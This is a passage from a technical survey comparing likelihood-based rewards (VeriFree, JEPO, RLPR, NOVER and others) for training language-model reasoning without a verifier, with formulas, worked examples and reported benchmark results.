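\nabla_\theta J_{\text{VeriFree}} &= \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,p\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + p\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big] \\[4pt]
\nabla_\theta J_{\text{JEPO}} &= \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,\log p\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + 1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big] \\[4pt]
\nabla_\theta J_{\text{LaTRO}} &= \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\Big(\log p - \beta \log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + 1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\Big]
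\end{aligned}$$

All three reinforce traces that make the reference answer likely. They differ more in the answer term, where VeriFree's weight depends on the trace and the other two use a fixed weight of 1.

Zhou and colleagues object to the fixed weight. They imagine a trace that subtracts some apples and gets 7 when the reference answer is 6. JEPO and LaTRO would still train the policy, with full weight, to write "6" after that trace, contradicting its own reasoning. VeriFree would barely do so, because a policy that has reasoned to 7 gives "6" a very low probability. A policy that learned to ignore its reasoning would also undermine the reward, which depends on the answer following from the trace.

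The algebra behind this is correct, but it applies fully only to the simple bound. In JEPO's multi-sample bound, the answer term is the gradient of the logarithm of an average, which gives each trace a weight of $p_i / \sum_j p_j$, its share of the group's total probability. The table shows the weight each method puts on the reference answer after each of the four traces, including the factor of $1/n$ where a method averages over the group.

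| Probability of the reference answer | VeriFree | JEPO, simple bound | JEPO, four-trace bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.563 |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

With the multi-sample bound, a bad trace hardly counts if the group contains a good one. The objection still applies when all four traces are bad. If each ended in 7 and gave "6" a probability of 0.01, the JEPO weights would still add to 1, while VeriFree's would add to 0.01.

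Zhou and colleagues only hypothesize that the fixed weight does harm in practice, and the apples example is an illustration, not the output of a trained model. They suggest this harm as one possible reason why earlier latent-variable methods had done worse than training with a verifier.

Tang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They put an adjustable weight on JEPO's answer term and found that values between 0 and 0.01 tended to work best on short mathematical answers. They speculate that a large weight encourages the policy to memorise the answer even when the reasoning is poor, which is close to Zhou and colleagues' explanation. For longer answers they needed a weight of around 1. They suggest that the trace for a proof is often just an outline, so the policy still has to learn how to write the proof itself. A weight that is too large for a short answer like "6" may therefore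 be necessary for a page-long argument.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' comparison is evidence against this, at least partly. They trained two models of 3 billion parameters on two mathematics collections, once with VeriFree's reward and once with its logarithm, which brings the fixed weight with it. When the models gave their most probable answer, the two rewards led to scores within a point of each other in all four cases. The logarithm should have done worse here if the fixed weight had taught the models to contradict their reasoning often. It did do worse, by about 7 to 11 points, when the models sampled their answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think that the logarithm penalizes a confident mistake so heavily that the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. Some of that probability could also come from practice at writing "6" after 7. The experiment can't separate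 the two explanations because the reward on the trace and the weight on the answer changed together. A direct test would keep the reward on the trace the same, vary only the weight, and count how often the model's answer contradicts its trace.

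## Turning token probabilities into one score

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, so one improbable token can bring the reward close to zero. Other methods also put the expert's answer after the policy's reasoning, but combine the token probabilities differently. The table applies five formulas to an example that *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses to argue against the product. In the formulas, $c_t$ is the probability of token $t$ of the reference answer, given the question, the trace and the reference tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. In the example, an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another.

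| Score | Formula | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t c_t$ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Length-normalised product | $\big(\prod_t c_t\big)^{1/T}$ | 0.185 | 0.316 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t c_t$ | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Sum of logs | $\sum_t \log c_t$ | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Mean log | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log c_t$ | −1.69 | −1.15 |

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the policy would write the reference answer word for word. It shrinks with length, so a twenty-token answer scores 0.12 even if every token has a probability of 0.9. Taking the $T$-th root removes the effect of length and gives 0.9. The mean gives credit for each well-predicted token separately, so a single token can't lower the score by more than $1/T$. The sum of logs rewards proportional improvement, so raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 adds as much as raising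 it from 0.2 to 1. The mean log is that sum divided by $T$. Reversing its sign and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, which is 5.4 for one trace and 3.2 for the other.

The choice of score matters less than it appears from the table, because the policy learns only from differences between attempts at the same question. Those attempts share one reference answer, so the product, its root and both log scores always rank them in the same order, though with different spacing. Only the mean probability can rank them differently. Under GRPO, the sum of logs and the mean log give identical advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels $T$.

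### When one token carries the answer

In the example, the product is five times as high for one trace as for the other, while the mean is only about 2% higher. Yu and colleagues prefer the mean because a low probability may only show that the expert used a synonym for the policy's preferred word. If the expert wrote "myocardial" where the policy would write "heart", the difference between 0.01 and 0.05 may have little to do with the reasoning.

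But the improbable token may also be the one that identifies the diagnosis. In the earlier clinical example, "myocardial" had a probability of 0.5 after the troponin trace and 0.02 after the pericarditis trace, and "infarction" had 0.98 after both. The products are 0.49 and 0.02, but the means are 0.74 and 0.50. The pericarditis trace has a mean of 0.50 despite its wrong diagnosis because the policy is given "myocardial" from the reference answer before it predicts "infarction", which is then likely after almost any trace.

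A small gap does no harm if nothing else varies, since GRPO would scale it up, but variation in the other tokens can outweigh it. Suppose the reference answer is a sentence of ten tokens, one of which names the diagnosis. A sound trace gives that token a probability of 0.9 and the other nine 0.8 each. A mistaken trace gives it 0.05 and the other nine 0.9 each, because its style is closer to the expert's. The mistaken trace then has the higher mean, 0.815 against 0.810, while the sound trace has the higher product, 0.12 against 0.02. Using the mean limits the effect of one improbable word, but it lets small differences of style outweigh the diagnosis.

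*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tries to find the decisive tokens automatically. Its reward gives more weight to reference tokens whose probabilities vary more between attempts at the same question. In the ten-token example, the diagnosis varies far more than the rest and would dominate the score. The method also limits probabilities to a middle range, since tokens that always stay below about 0.05 tend to reflect the expert's style, and those above about 0.85 are predictable. With a floor of 0.05, the two traces in Yu and colleagues' example would get the same score. However, variation doesn't prove that a token depends on the reasoning. The probability of "myocardial" would also vary if some attempts led towards "heart attack" and others towards "myocardial infarction", which differ only in wording.

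The formula also affects how strongly each token counts in methods that keep VeriFree's answer term, which trains the policy to write the reference answer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) derives these weights. Under the mean, a token's weight is $c_t/T$, which is 0.003, 0.233 and 0.300 for the tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, so the policy is trained least on the token it predicts worst. The product and the sum of logs give every token in the answer the same weight.

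### The gain from reasoning in RLPR

RLPR treats the score as a fixed number, with no answer term, and uses it to reinforce the whole response, including the answer the policy wrote. If the troponin trace ends in "heart attack", those words become more probable, so training doesn't push the policy directly towards the expert's vocabulary. But if a good trace ends in a wrong answer, RLPR reinforces that answer too.

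Some reference answers are easy to predict without any reasoning. Crushing chest pain already suggests a myocardial infarction. Yu and colleagues therefore compute the mean a second time, with the reference answer placed directly after the question, and subtract it. If $r$ is the mean after the trace and $r'$ the mean without one, the reward is

$$\hat r = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, r - r')\big)$$

Subtracting $r'$ has no effect by itself, because $r'$ is the same for every attempt at a question and the group baseline would remove it. *NOVER* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a similar correction and therefore leaves it out of its method. In RLPR, any difference must come from the clipping, which gives a reward of 0 to every trace that does no better than no reasoning. The table shows four invented traces for a question where $r'$ is 0.55, with the advantages that GRPO would compute.

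| Mean after the trace | Advantage from the plain mean | Reward in RLPR | Advantage in RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | +1.43 | 0.19 | +1.67 |
| 0.60 | +0.32 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| 0.50 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 0.40 | −1.27 | 0 | −0.77 |

Clipping gives the two unhelpful traces the same reward and concentrates the reward on the best trace. The trace at 0.60, which helped a little, now has a slightly negative advantage.

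RLPR also drops questions whose rewards hardly vary. When rewards are either 0 or 1, a training procedure can discard the questions that every attempt gets right or every attempt gets wrong. Continuous scores have no such clear cutoff, so Yu and colleagues drop a question if the standard deviation of the rewards within its group of eight attempts falls below a threshold. The threshold follows a running average because the typical spread changes during training. Without this filter, GRPO would magnify trivial differences between rewards, as it can with a verifier's soft rewards.

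### Testing the score against human labels

Yu and colleagues tested whether the mean probability separates right answers from wrong ones. They took eight responses per question from an existing model and had people label them. They kept 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones, each with both right and wrong responses.

The measure is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the pass mark falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. For a checker that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is $(1 + J)/2$, where $J$ is Youden's index from the discussion of verifier errors.

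The rule-based checker had an AUC of 0.95 on mathematics and 0.61 on general questions, or a $J$ of 0.90 and 0.22. Ma and colleagues' verifier had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.69. Yu and colleagues report that the mean probability improved on that verifier by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general questions, even when they computed it with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They found almost no correlation between the score and response length.

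This is good evidence that the score contains information about correctness, although the test covers only 100 questions. It is weaker evidence against verifiers in general, because Ma and colleagues' verifier is small and some of its errors came from trouble reading the response. A graded score also avoids the ties that yes-or-no verdicts produce. The model that wrote the responses hadn't trained on the score, so the test can't show whether a model trained on the score would learn to inflate it.

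Yu and colleagues then removed parts of RLPR one at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version. The table gives percentage accuracy on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems in science, and on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems.

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Complete RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtraction and clipping | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without filtering | 52.5 | 55.1 |
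| Sequence likelihood instead of the mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |

The last row is below even the untrained model, which scored 41.4% and 37.6%. The product can work on short answers, since VeriFree uses it successfully on answers of fewer than seven tokens, but RLPR's training data has no such limit. Yu and colleagues don't make clear which product they tested. They define sequence likelihood with the $T$-th root, but they explain the result by saying that a token at 0.0001 instead of 0.00001 makes the reward ten times larger, which is true only without the root. So the experiment shows that a product can fail badly on longer answers, but not that the length-normalised product would. Kwiatkowski and colleagues later compared several of these scores under matched conditions.

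Yu and colleagues also tried the score on mathematics, where a program can already check answers. Adding it to the rule-based reward raised TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered Minerva from 50.0% to 49.0%. They argue that a graded score is useful because "199" is a better answer than "1" when the reference is "200". But the score is not based on comparing the policy's answer with the reference, so it can favour "199" only if the reasoning behind that answer also makes "200" more likely.

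### Ranking traces by perplexity in NOVER

Liu and colleagues designed NOVER for tasks with longer and more open answers, including explanations, stories and translations. Its score is the perplexity of the reference answer with an adjustment for the length of the trace. If $|z|$ is the number of tokens in the trace, the score is

$$P = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T \cdot N}\sum_{t} \log c_t\Big), \qquad N = \max\big(1,\, 1 + \log |z|\big)$$

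A lower $P$ is better. Liu and colleagues introduce $N$ to reduce the length bias of perplexity, but it also favours long traces. Suppose a 100-token trace and a 400-token trace both give the reference answer an ordinary perplexity of 5.4. The short trace gets a $P$ of 1.35 and the long one 1.27. The long trace would still match the short one's $P$ if its ordinary perplexity were 8.2.

NOVER ranks the attempts at each question instead of using $P$ directly as the reward, because changes in $P$ differ so much in size from one question to another that training became unstable. For open-ended tasks, eight attempts get rewards of 1, 0.875, 0.75 and so on down to 0.125. For questions with an objectively correct answer, the best attempt gets 1 and the others get 0. Ranking prevents extreme values, but it always gives the full reward to the attempt with the lowest perplexity, even if all eight are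 equally bad and the difference is tiny. Unlike RLPR, NOVER has no filter for such groups.

A separate efficiency reward counts how many other attempts have traces that are both longer and higher in perplexity than the one being scored, which counteracts the advantage $N$ gives to long traces. An attempt earns either reward only if it puts its reasoning and its answer between the required tags.

The policy doesn't score its own traces directly. A slowly changing copy does, because an entirely frozen scorer would fall out of step as the policy improved, while Liu and colleagues wanted the perplexities to stay stable. Every 100 training steps, the copy moves a tenth of the way towards the current policy:

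$$\pi_p \leftarrow 0.9\,\pi_p + 0.1\,\pi_\theta$$

If the policy stopped changing, the copy would close half the gap between them in about 700 steps. Keeping the copy takes little extra memory, because training changes only added weights, about 0.4% of the model, and the two versions share the rest. Computing the rewards takes about 5% of training time.

Without these safeguards, training failed in two ways. In a *reasoning explosion*, the traces became very long and garbled and broke the required format. In a *reasoning collapse*, they shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question. Updating the scorer prevented most of these failures, though explosions still occurred occasionally. With the efficiency reward and the format condition but no scorer updates, the policy could recover from a failure, but failures kept recurring. With all the safeguards combined,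 Liu and colleagues report stable training for more than 200,000 steps. The length factor may have contributed to the explosions, but they didn't test the method without it.

NOVER raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven sets of tasks from 31.1% to 47.3%, compared with 38.9% for supervised fine-tuning. It did worse than fine-tuning on false-premise questions from FANToM, a collection of conversations. Such a question may ask what someone thinks about a topic discussed before they joined, and the right response is that the person doesn't know about it. The model scored 14.6% on these questions before training, 23.4% with NOVER and 29.7% with fine-tuning. NOVER can only reinforce what the model already writes, and the model rarely questioned the premise, whereas fine-tuning gave it examples of replies that did.

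An example in the paper shows that it can be hard to tell what the perplexity rewards. The question asks how the body eliminates excess cholesterol and how fibre affects the process. The trace with the better score, 1.41 against 1.52, correctly describes fibre binding bile acids so that more of them leave the body, but it wrongly describes the small intestine, instead of the liver, turning cholesterol into bile acids. The other trace describes the liver's role correctly but gets the effect of fibre wrong. Liu and colleagues consider the better-scoring trace clearly superior. However, it also opens with "the gastrohepatic cycle", a phrase in the first sentence of the reference answer, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of its lead comes from the physiology and how much from the phrase.

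### Weighting the words of the trace

RLPR and NOVER give each trace a single score, so a wasted sentence gets the same credit as the decisive one. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, add a weight for each token. They begin with the sum of logs for the whole trace and turn it into an advantage $A$ in the usual way. Then they show the policy the question together with the reference answer and measure how probable each token of its own trace has become:

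$$d_t = \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, y^*, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

The second term comes from the frozen original model, which doesn't get the answer. A high $d_t$ suggests that the token fits the reference answer. Piao and Park standardise these values within each trace, cap the extremes and rescale them to weights $w_t$ between −1 and 1. The advantage for each token is then

$$A_t = A + 0.1\,|A|\,w_t$$

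If a trace has an advantage of 1.2, a token with a weight of 1 gets 1.32 and one with a weight of −1 gets 1.08. In a trace with an advantage of −1.2, the same two tokens get −1.08 and −1.32, so training lowers the probability of the fitting token, the one with a weight of 1, more slowly. The adjustment cannot turn a positive advantage into a negative one.

When Piao and Park added the raw values without a cap or a limit, the policy's behaviour swung back and forth during training, even though the cap affected fewer than 5% of tokens and only about 1% would have changed sign. The table gives average accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

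| Training | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Reward for the right answer | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Sum of logs, no token weights | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| Token weights without controls | 31.9 | 34.3 |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The evidence for the token weights is weaker than it looks in the last row. More than half of the gain in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where the weights added four correct answers. Without AMC23, the average gain falls from 2.5 points to 1.2. The results also vary erratically with the strength of the adjustment. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 brings the method closer to the plain sum of logs, yet the general average dropped to 34.5%, lower than with either 0.1 or the plain sum. Doubling or quadrupling it also left the general average below that of the plain sum. These changes look more like variation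 between training runs than an effect of the weights.

Because $d_t$ compares the current policy with the original model, it rises for any token that training has made more common, even one unrelated to the answer. Piao and Park acknowledge that it may reflect formatting or words that give the answer away.

### Likelihood gains step by step

Another way to find the useful parts of a trace is to check the reference answer's probability after every step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, have the policy number its steps and compute the mean log of the reference answer after each one. Call this $\ell_k$ after step $k$, and $\ell_0$ after the question alone. A step earns credit only if it sets a new record:

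$$g_k = \max\Big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Big)$$

Suppose the policy reasons about the heart patient in four steps, with these invented values:

| Step | Mean log afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| (question alone) | −2.0 | |
| "The electrocardiogram shows ST elevation." | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| "The sac around the heart may be inflamed." | −1.8 | 0 |
| "But the elevation is limited to three leads." | −1.4 | 0.1 |
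| "Troponin is rising, so heart muscle is dying." | −0.3 | 1.1 |

If every rise earned credit, the total would be 2.0, including 0.3 for making up the ground lost on the detour. A policy could then collect extra reward by lowering the probability and raising it again. With the record rule, the total is 1.7, which is exactly the best value minus the starting value:

$$\sum_k g_k = \max_k \ell_k - \ell_0$$

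None of this needs the expert's reasoning. The standard version doesn't give the steps separate credit. Wang and colleagues add up the gains, compare the total with those of other attempts and apply the resulting advantage to every token of the reasoning, so the remark about the inflamed sac gets as much credit as the one about troponin. The comparison also cancels $\ell_0$, as it cancels $r'$ in RLPR, so the reward is in effect the highest value that the trace reaches after any step. If the trace added a fifth step and ended with pericarditis, its score would stay the same. A separate, much more heavily weighted reward for the right final answer is meant to discourage this, so the method needs answers that a program can check.

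Wang and colleagues also tried a version that assigns the gains to individual steps. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 64.4% on four text benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the version that spreads the credit evenly. Rewarding only right answers gave 63.9%, and the complete method, which also fine-tunes the policy on its own correct responses, gave 65.1%. These are single runs, and none of the differences is large.

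The likelihood gives some indication of how well a partial trace is going. Wang and colleagues took 225 intermediate points from solutions to grade-school problems and had the model finish the solution 32 times from each point. The share of right answers had a rank correlation of 0.62 with $\ell_k$ and only 0.25 with the step's position in the solution.

The benefit of checking every step, rather than once at the end, is less clear. Using the step gains as the main training signal led to an average of 63.0%, compared with 60.5% for the likelihood after the complete trace. But in another test on the grade-school solutions, the gain from start to finish predicted success almost as well as the total of the step gains, with correlations of 0.670 and 0.671. Most traces probably ended at or near their best point, in which case the two rewards would hardly differ. The 2.5-point gap may have arisen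 later in training, when the traces had changed, or by chance.

Wang and colleagues point out that a step can also raise the likelihood without being valid. Longer traces have more chances to reach a new highest likelihood through noise. *OPERA* (2026) tries to reduce the effect of this noise by counting only whether a step raises the log-probability, not by how much. It applies this to steps in which the policy reconsiders its reasoning, which it identifies with a list of keywords. This stops one large fluctuation from dominating the reward, but a tiny accidental rise then counts as much as a real insight.

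*IG-Search* (2026) trains policies that look up documents while they reason. It computes the mean log-probability of the reference answer's tokens twice, once with the documents the search found and once with randomly chosen documents in their place. The reward for the search step is the first value minus the second, so the step gets no credit for an increase that random documents would also have produced.

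## Long answers, reworded answers and a model that scores itself

All the scores in the previous section measure how well the policy predicts the exact wording of the expert's answer. That works best when the answer is short and has only one natural wording. The probability of a longer answer can be too small to learn from, and differences in wording can make a worse trace score higher than a better one. A policy that computes its own reward may also learn to raise that reward without reasoning better.

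### Probabilities too small to learn from

Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens, and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.90 after one trace and 0.92 after another.

| Score | 0.90 per token | 0.92 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.000027 | 0.00024 |
| Sum of logs | −10.5 | −8.3 |

If these are the only two attempts, VeriFree's leave-one-out baseline gives them advantages of −0.0002 and +0.0002. With the sum of logs, the advantages are −2.2 and +2.2, about ten thousand times as large. A short answer in the same batch might have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 after two traces. With the product, its advantages would be −0.5 and +0.5, so it would supply nearly all of the gradient.

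Dividing by the spread of the rewards, as GRPO does, would make the two advantages larger again. But it wouldn't help VeriFree's answer term, which uses the tiny probability itself as its weight. Real answers are also much harder to predict than this example suggests. On mathematical proofs, an untrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged a log-probability of −1.29 per token, or a probability of about 0.28. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-56}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If every attempt has a reward of zero, scaling the rewards can't recover the differences between attempts.

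### Similar accuracy on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the main scores under matched conditions. They trained the instruction-following versions of two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training questions, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, contain mathematics problems with short answers. The other two datasets have about 50,000 examples each and mostly long answers. Alpaca pairs everyday instructions with model-generated responses, and NuminaProof pairs theorems with proofs.

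The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to produce the reference answer from the question without a reasoning trace. For short answers, they added a conventional reward for an exact match. All the runs with rewards used leave-one-out baselines without dividing by the spread, so the sum of logs and the mean log weighted questions differently.

The next table covers short answers, with 32 attempts per question. Accuracy is a percentage, averaged over the four combinations of model and dataset. "Most probable" means the model chose the most likely token at each step, and "sampled" means it drew its tokens at random according to their probabilities.

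| Training | Most probable answer | Sampled answer | Perplexity of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 10.9 | 8.9–137 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no trace | 13.5 | 8.4 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Exact match | 41.4 | 41.0 | 8.3–34.9 |
| Product | 42.8 | 40.0 | 5.9–15.3 |
| Mean | 42.8 | 34.1 | 2.0–3.7 |
| Sum of logs | 42.6 | 30.7 | 1.6–2.3 |
| Mean log | 42.5 | 30.4 | 1.6–2.3 |

When the models gave their most probable answer, all the rewards did about equally well. The likelihood rewards were slightly ahead of exact match on average, but much of their lead came from one combination, Llama on DeepScaleR. The methods differed more under sampling, where the two log rewards lost about 12 points and the product lost fewer than three. As mentioned in the discussion of VeriFree, the researchers think that a log reward teaches the model to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This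 also explains the low perplexities in the last column, since the reference answer rarely ends up with a probability close to zero.

The weakness of log rewards nearly disappears if the model always gives its most probable answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think the simple log reward did poorly on MATH in JEPO's original experiments because the models sampled their answers.

They tested JEPO's multi-sample bound with only four attempts per question because it is harder to run efficiently with large groups. They concluded that the bound wasn't worth the extra complexity, because it raised accuracy by only about one point over the sum of logs when the models gave their most probable answer. But with sampled answers, average accuracy was 31.2% with the bound and 26.5% with the sum of logs, so the bound may be worthwhile when a model's answers are sampled.

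### The reasoning disappears on long answers

No program can mark the long answers, so the researchers measured only how well each trained model predicted reference answers it hadn't seen. The table gives the perplexity and, in brackets, the average length of the trace in tokens.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
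| Product | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mean | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Sum of logs | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |

On the proofs, the models learned nothing from the product. On Alpaca, it improved Qwen but made Llama worse. Alpaca contains some shorter answers, which may have dominated the gradient.

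The other rewards reached almost the same perplexity as supervised fine-tuning because the policies had stopped reasoning and were learning to reproduce the expert's text. Llama's traces on the proofs shrank from 474 tokens to about nine. These lengths include the formatting around the trace, which accounts for all five tokens under supervised fine-tuning, so only about four tokens of reasoning remained. Without a trace, only the answer term of the log reward's gradient is left, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

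Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the log-probability as the only reward that works well on both short and long answers, but the mean probability came very close. Its perplexity on long answers was at most 0.03 higher, and it was more accurate on short answers when the models sampled. The log-probability's clearest advantage is its lower perplexity on short answers.

To find out why the traces shrank, the researchers had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions per dataset. For a given question, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer traces, both on MATH and on the proofs. When traces from all the proof questions were pooled, the correlation between length and log-probability was slightly positive, but the baseline compares only traces for the same question, so training pushed the policy towards shorter ones. With the plain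 probability on MATH, the correlation within questions was slightly positive, and the traces didn't shrink. With log rewards, traces on the short-answer datasets shrank at first but later recovered.

The untrained model also predicted the reference answer better when it directly followed the question than when it followed a trace. So at the start of training, the quickest way to raise the reward is to remove the trace.

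The researchers tried two ways to keep the traces from shrinking. One was a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. The other subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each token a trace fell below a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens. Both methods kept the traces longer, but the reference answers became less probable than with the short traces.

A third attempt addressed the possibility that the models weren't used to writing a long answer after a trace. The researchers had the original Llama model write traces for the proofs and fine-tuned it to produce the reference proof after each trace, without training it on the traces themselves. When they trained this model with the log rewards, its traces settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity was still no better than supervised fine-tuning achieved with the same amount of computation.

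The researchers suggest two explanations for why the reasoning didn't help. The first is that long traces may take longer to improve because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. If so, the minimum length should have given the models time to learn, and this explanation also doesn't account for the difference between the log and the product on short answers. The second is that a long answer may give the model room to reason internally while it writes, so it doesn't need a separate trace. The researchers propose testing the second explanation with answers of intermediate length.

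The way the score works may also contribute. When the policy predicts the 200th token of a proof, it already has the expert's first 199 tokens, which contain most of the reasoning it needs, so a trace written beforehand adds little. In a proof, the reference answer is largely the expert's reasoning itself, so rewarding the proof's likelihood is close to rewarding imitation of that reasoning.

### A better result on proofs after longer training

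Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs from the same source, NuminaMath. They took about 58,000 proofs, held out a test set, and trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the rest. At both sizes, the model trained with JEPO predicted the test proofs better than the one trained with supervised fine-tuning after the same number of passes through the data, and it was still ahead at the end of training.

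Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that these runs were about ten times longer than their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 128 questions per step, compared with their eight, and the learning rate was 25 times lower. The models were also larger. JEPO's reward alone can't explain the better result, because in the smaller experiment it only matched supervised fine-tuning. Longer training may well be the reason, but nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

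The answer term was essential to JEPO's success. In tests with the 70-billion-parameter model, reducing its weight from 1 to 0.01 slowed learning considerably, and removing it left the model's performance permanently lower. Much of the improvement therefore came from practice at writing the experts' proofs, although JEPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning suggests that the traces also helped.

On long answers, the multi-sample bound can give nearly all the weight to one trace. The two 100-token scores in the earlier example differ by a factor of nine, so the better trace would get 90% of the weight in JEPO's answer term. With 1,000 tokens at the same per-token probabilities, the factor would be about 3.5 billion. If one trace in a group of four is that far ahead, the other three each get an advantage of $\log(3/4)$, or about −0.29, however bad they are. Averaging the log-probability over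 the tokens before comparing the traces would even out the weights, but Tang and colleagues found that JEPO didn't work well on proofs with this change.

They judged the proofs only by likelihood because they considered long proofs too hard for even the strongest models of 2025 to grade. A lower perplexity shows that a model has become better at predicting how an expert would write a proof, but not that its own proofs are more often correct or that its traces contain better ideas.

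### When the right answer uses other words

Even when answers are short, their wording can distort the reward. Suppose two traces for the clinical question lead to these invented probabilities, and the reference answer is still "myocardial infarction".

| | Troponin trace | Undecided trace |
|---|---|---|
| "heart attack" | 0.85 | 0 |
| "myocardial infarction" | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answers | 0.05 | 0.70 |
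| Chance of a right answer | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| VeriFree's reward | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The troponin trace is more than three times as likely to end in a right answer, but its reward is only a third as large. VeriFree's baseline gives it an advantage of −0.20 and the other trace +0.20. Taking the logarithm of the rewards doesn't change which trace ranks higher. Averaging the token probabilities doesn't either if "infarction" is almost certain after "myocardial", since the troponin trace then scores about 0.54 and the other about 0.64. A perfect answer-equivalence verifier would accept both wordings, so its rewards would average 0.95 for the troponin trace and 0.30 for the other.

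Let $s(z)$ be the chance that the policy gives a right answer after trace $z$, and $w(z)$ the share of those right answers that use the expert's wording. Then

$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = s(z)\,w(z)$$

For the troponin trace, $s$ is 0.95 and $w$ is about 0.105. For the undecided trace, $s$ is 0.30 and $w$ is 1. If $w$ were the same for every trace, it would reduce all the rewards for a question by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. But models tend to continue in the vocabulary they have already used. A trace about dying heart muscle is more likely to lead to "heart attack", and one full of clinical terms to "myocardial infarction". The reward therefore favours reasoning in the expert's vocabulary, even though it is calculated without the expert's reasoning.

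The answer term can reduce this problem over time. Once the policy nearly always writes "myocardial infarction" for a heart attack, $w$ is close to 1 after both traces. But VeriFree teaches this wording slowly after the troponin trace, because the weight there is only 0.10. Consistent wording among the experts also helps. If some write "MI" and others "heart attack", the policy can't predict which the next reference will use. When the answer is a full sentence, $w$ is small after every trace, and variation in $w$ may matter more than the difference in $s$.

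In an experiment with about 22,000 mathematics problems, Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the verdicts of Sympy, a symbolic algebra program that could check at most 60% of the answers. The model became more accurate on test problems, but the reference answers didn't become more probable. Tang and colleagues explain that the total probability of all the answers Sympy accepts can rise without the dataset's version becoming more probable.

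A model trained with JEPO nevertheless learned to answer correctly from a single reference wording. The researchers also measured accuracy with a language model that rechecked the answers Sympy rejected. By this measure, the JEPO model learned faster than one trained with Sympy and finished slightly ahead, particularly on problems Sympy couldn't check. It improved more slowly when Sympy alone checked the answers. A combined method, which used Sympy's results for a question if at least one attempt passed and JEPO otherwise, did well by both measures.

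### Adding other correct answers

The most direct remedy is the sum over all acceptable wordings mentioned earlier. It gives the correct values in the clinical example, 0.95 and 0.30, but someone has to list the wordings first. Wang and colleagues define their stepwise score for one or more equivalent reference answers but use only one in their main experiments.

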